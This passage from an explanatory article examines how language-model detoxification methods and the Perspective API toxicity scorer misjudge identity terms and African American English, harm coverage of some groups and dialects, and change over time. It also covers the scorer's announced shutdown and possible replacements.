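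The table shows the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, again the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Method | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.25 |
| Strictest filter on training data | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.05 |
| All three combined | 0.01 |

Human annotators then rated 300 texts per setting. They agreed that detoxification worked, and generally gave lower toxicity scores to the methods with lower automatic scores. They also found the text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before. But after strong detoxification, they considered most of the texts that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With non-toxic prompts, the correlation between human and API scores for these texts was −0.33 for the model with the strictest data filter. The combination of all three methods produced only three such texts,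 too few to say much about.

Many of the false alarms involved identity terms. In the standard model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of flagged texts (those scoring above 0.5), compared with 0.7% of all texts. With the strictest data filter, its share among flagged texts rose to 30.2%, and the share for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Detoxification had removed much of the real abuse, so the classifier's mistakes made up more of the flagged texts that remained. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote "gay" more often.

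The way Perspective API produces its scores may add to this. Welbl and colleagues treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic. However, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.75 would then be three times as likely for a toxic text as for a non-toxic one. If only 5% of a model's texts are toxic, the chance that a text with this score is toxic is 0.05 × 3 / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95), or about 14%. A more effective detoxification method lowers this chance further because it makes toxic texts rarer.

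Automatic scores and human ratings also disagree about dialect. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the standard model's automatically scored toxicity probability was 0.72 after tweets in African American English (AAE) and 0.59 after white-aligned ones. With the strictest data filter, these fell to 0.22 and 0.14. Human annotators saw no such gap. Their average toxicity ratings for the AAE and white-aligned prompts were 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. With 100 texts per condition, the annotators could have missed a small difference, but the automatic scores suggest a large one.

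### Which topics and dialects lost coverage

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the models predict human-written text, using the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. These results come from the models trained on filtered data, so they reflect changed weights, not a penalty during decoding. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic web documents, a 19% increase in perplexity, and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones, which more than doubled the perplexity.

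For harmless text, the increase depended on the subject:

- **Gender:** The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women.
- **Ethnicity:** Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, and then had the largest increase.
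- **Dialect:** AAE tweets started with a higher loss than white-aligned ones, 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

The output filter seems much less harmful on this measure, with increases between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues prove that the measure can hardly detect the damage such a filter does. If the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. If a biased filter rejects 99% of 100-token texts about female actors, these texts become up to a hundred times rarer in the output, but the loss per token on them rises by at most −ln(0.01)/100, or about 0.046. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is good evidence of it.

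Both audits tested models that only continue a text. Chat models also go through safety training, which changes their weights so that they refuse certain requests. The false refusals in the SafeDecoding tests are a related problem, but they concern sensitive topics, so they don't show what happens to dialects. Filtering training data can also affect chat models. Hartmann and colleagues note that Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective API to do this, and that Cohere has described a similar procedure. A model trained on filtered data can be worse at AAE even if nobody adjusts its logits.

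### How much of the damage comes from the labels

Some of the loss would occur even with perfect labels. PPLM doubled perplexity even on harmless white-aligned tweets, partly because its classifier was trained on comments, not tweets. Training on 22% of the documents also made Welbl and colleagues' model worse in general. Its score on a test of long-range connections in text fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model with less than a third of the parameters scored 41.9%.

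The labels explain the differences between groups better than general damage does. General damage should affect sentences about female and male actors equally, since they come from the same encyclopedia and the model predicted them equally well before detoxification. It also doesn't explain why text about Hispanic Americans went from the easiest to predict to the most affected. The case is less clear for AAE, because only 0.07% of the training documents were in AAE and general damage may affect unfamiliar text more. The most direct test would be to repeat the audits with the same methods and corrected labels.

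A strong penalty also magnifies any bias in the labels, as in the earlier GeDi example with the name of a minority group. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the gap between the dialects widened as they strengthened each method.

### Better labels, matched experts and weaker penalties

Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the correct ones.

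Relabelling existing data also helps. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, then used the translations to correct the tweets' labels. The researchers agreed with 84% of the corrections. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets than classifiers debiased with any of the automatic methods tested, and its overall accuracy score (F1) fell by only one point.

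The Wikipedia comments used to train the classifier contained too few harmless uses of "gay", a problem that better labels wouldn't have solved. Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that use identity terms harmlessly. They tested the classifier on made-up sentences containing many different identity terms, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all gay people". The chance that it scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 94.6%, so the choice of passages mattered. The figure barely changed on ordinary comments.

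Sap and colleagues measured only how people label tweets, and the other two experiments measured classifiers. Better labels and fairer classifiers should make a fairer guide for a language model, but none of the three experiments tested whether they do.

Matched experts, as in DExperts, cancel out words that are common in online comments of every kind, which is why adding the expert made the text much more fluent than using the anti-expert alone. They don't cancel out a word that is more common in toxic comments than in others. In Dixon and colleagues' data, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, in about 0.23% of the rest. The contrast between two models trained on such data would preserve that ratio, and α = 2 would square it. An operator may therefore need better labels as well as matched experts, because they address separate faults.

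A weaker penalty reduces the harm to dialects and identity terms, as the experiment with GeDi's ω shows, but it also lets more toxic text through. The right strength may also differ between models. *UniDetox* (2025) compared several detoxification methods on OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 models, and DExperts' results varied more across models than those of the paper's own method, which trains models on specially generated text.

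The penalty could also depend on context, so that it applies to "gay" in an insult but not in "My brother is gay". GeDi and DExperts can already do this in principle, because their small models take the whole text so far as input. Dixon and colleagues' classifier could also use surrounding words, but they explain that it didn't because it had too few training examples where context made a difference. Soft contrastive decoding strengthens the penalty wherever the models' predictions differ, but this wouldn't protect harmless identity terms, because a biased toxic model's predictions differ from the base model's on those terms too.

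### A yardstick that changes and is about to disappear

Most of the toxicity results in the preceding sections come from Perspective API, which Jigsaw has retrained repeatedly, sometimes without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring Gehman and colleagues' prompts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which the paper reports as a 49% reduction, although these counts give 46%. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 sentences with scores of at least 0.75, but after the rescoring only 5,228 sentences scored that high.

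The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had kept each model's original score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts from all 37 models, 24 changed rank, even though the benchmark was only about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

The ranking of detoxification methods was more stable. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts from GeDi, DExperts, PPLM and two other methods. All the scores fell, but most fell to a roughly similar degree, so DExperts' advantage over GeDi doesn't seem to depend on the scorer's version. Further training on non-toxic text improved relative to the other methods. UDDIA, a 2022 method, got worse relative to them, although its average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within a few months. A new method can therefore appear better only because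 its developers scored it later and copied older figures for the other methods. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts at the same time and publishing the date.

Retraining can also reduce bias, so the 2019 scores for AAE phrases may no longer hold. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can't trace the cause of the remaining disparities, because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. They reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They also describe a circular process in which Perspective API supplies the training labels for a detoxification method and then scores the result, so a model that inherits the classifier's mistakes gets a good score. They name DExperts as an example, which isn't quite accurate, because its expert and anti-expert were trained on human labels, although these came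 from a dataset that Jigsaw published. The description fits Welbl and colleagues' data filter better, which is one reason their human ratings are important.

According to its closure notice, Perspective API stopped accepting new requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare another classifier with Perspective after it shuts down at the end of 2026, but they won't be able to score new text with it.

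The available replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and, according to its documentation, may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing the model's name. Open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harmful text, so two studies that use the same classifier may measure different things. For new tests, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a fixed version of an open-weight classifier.
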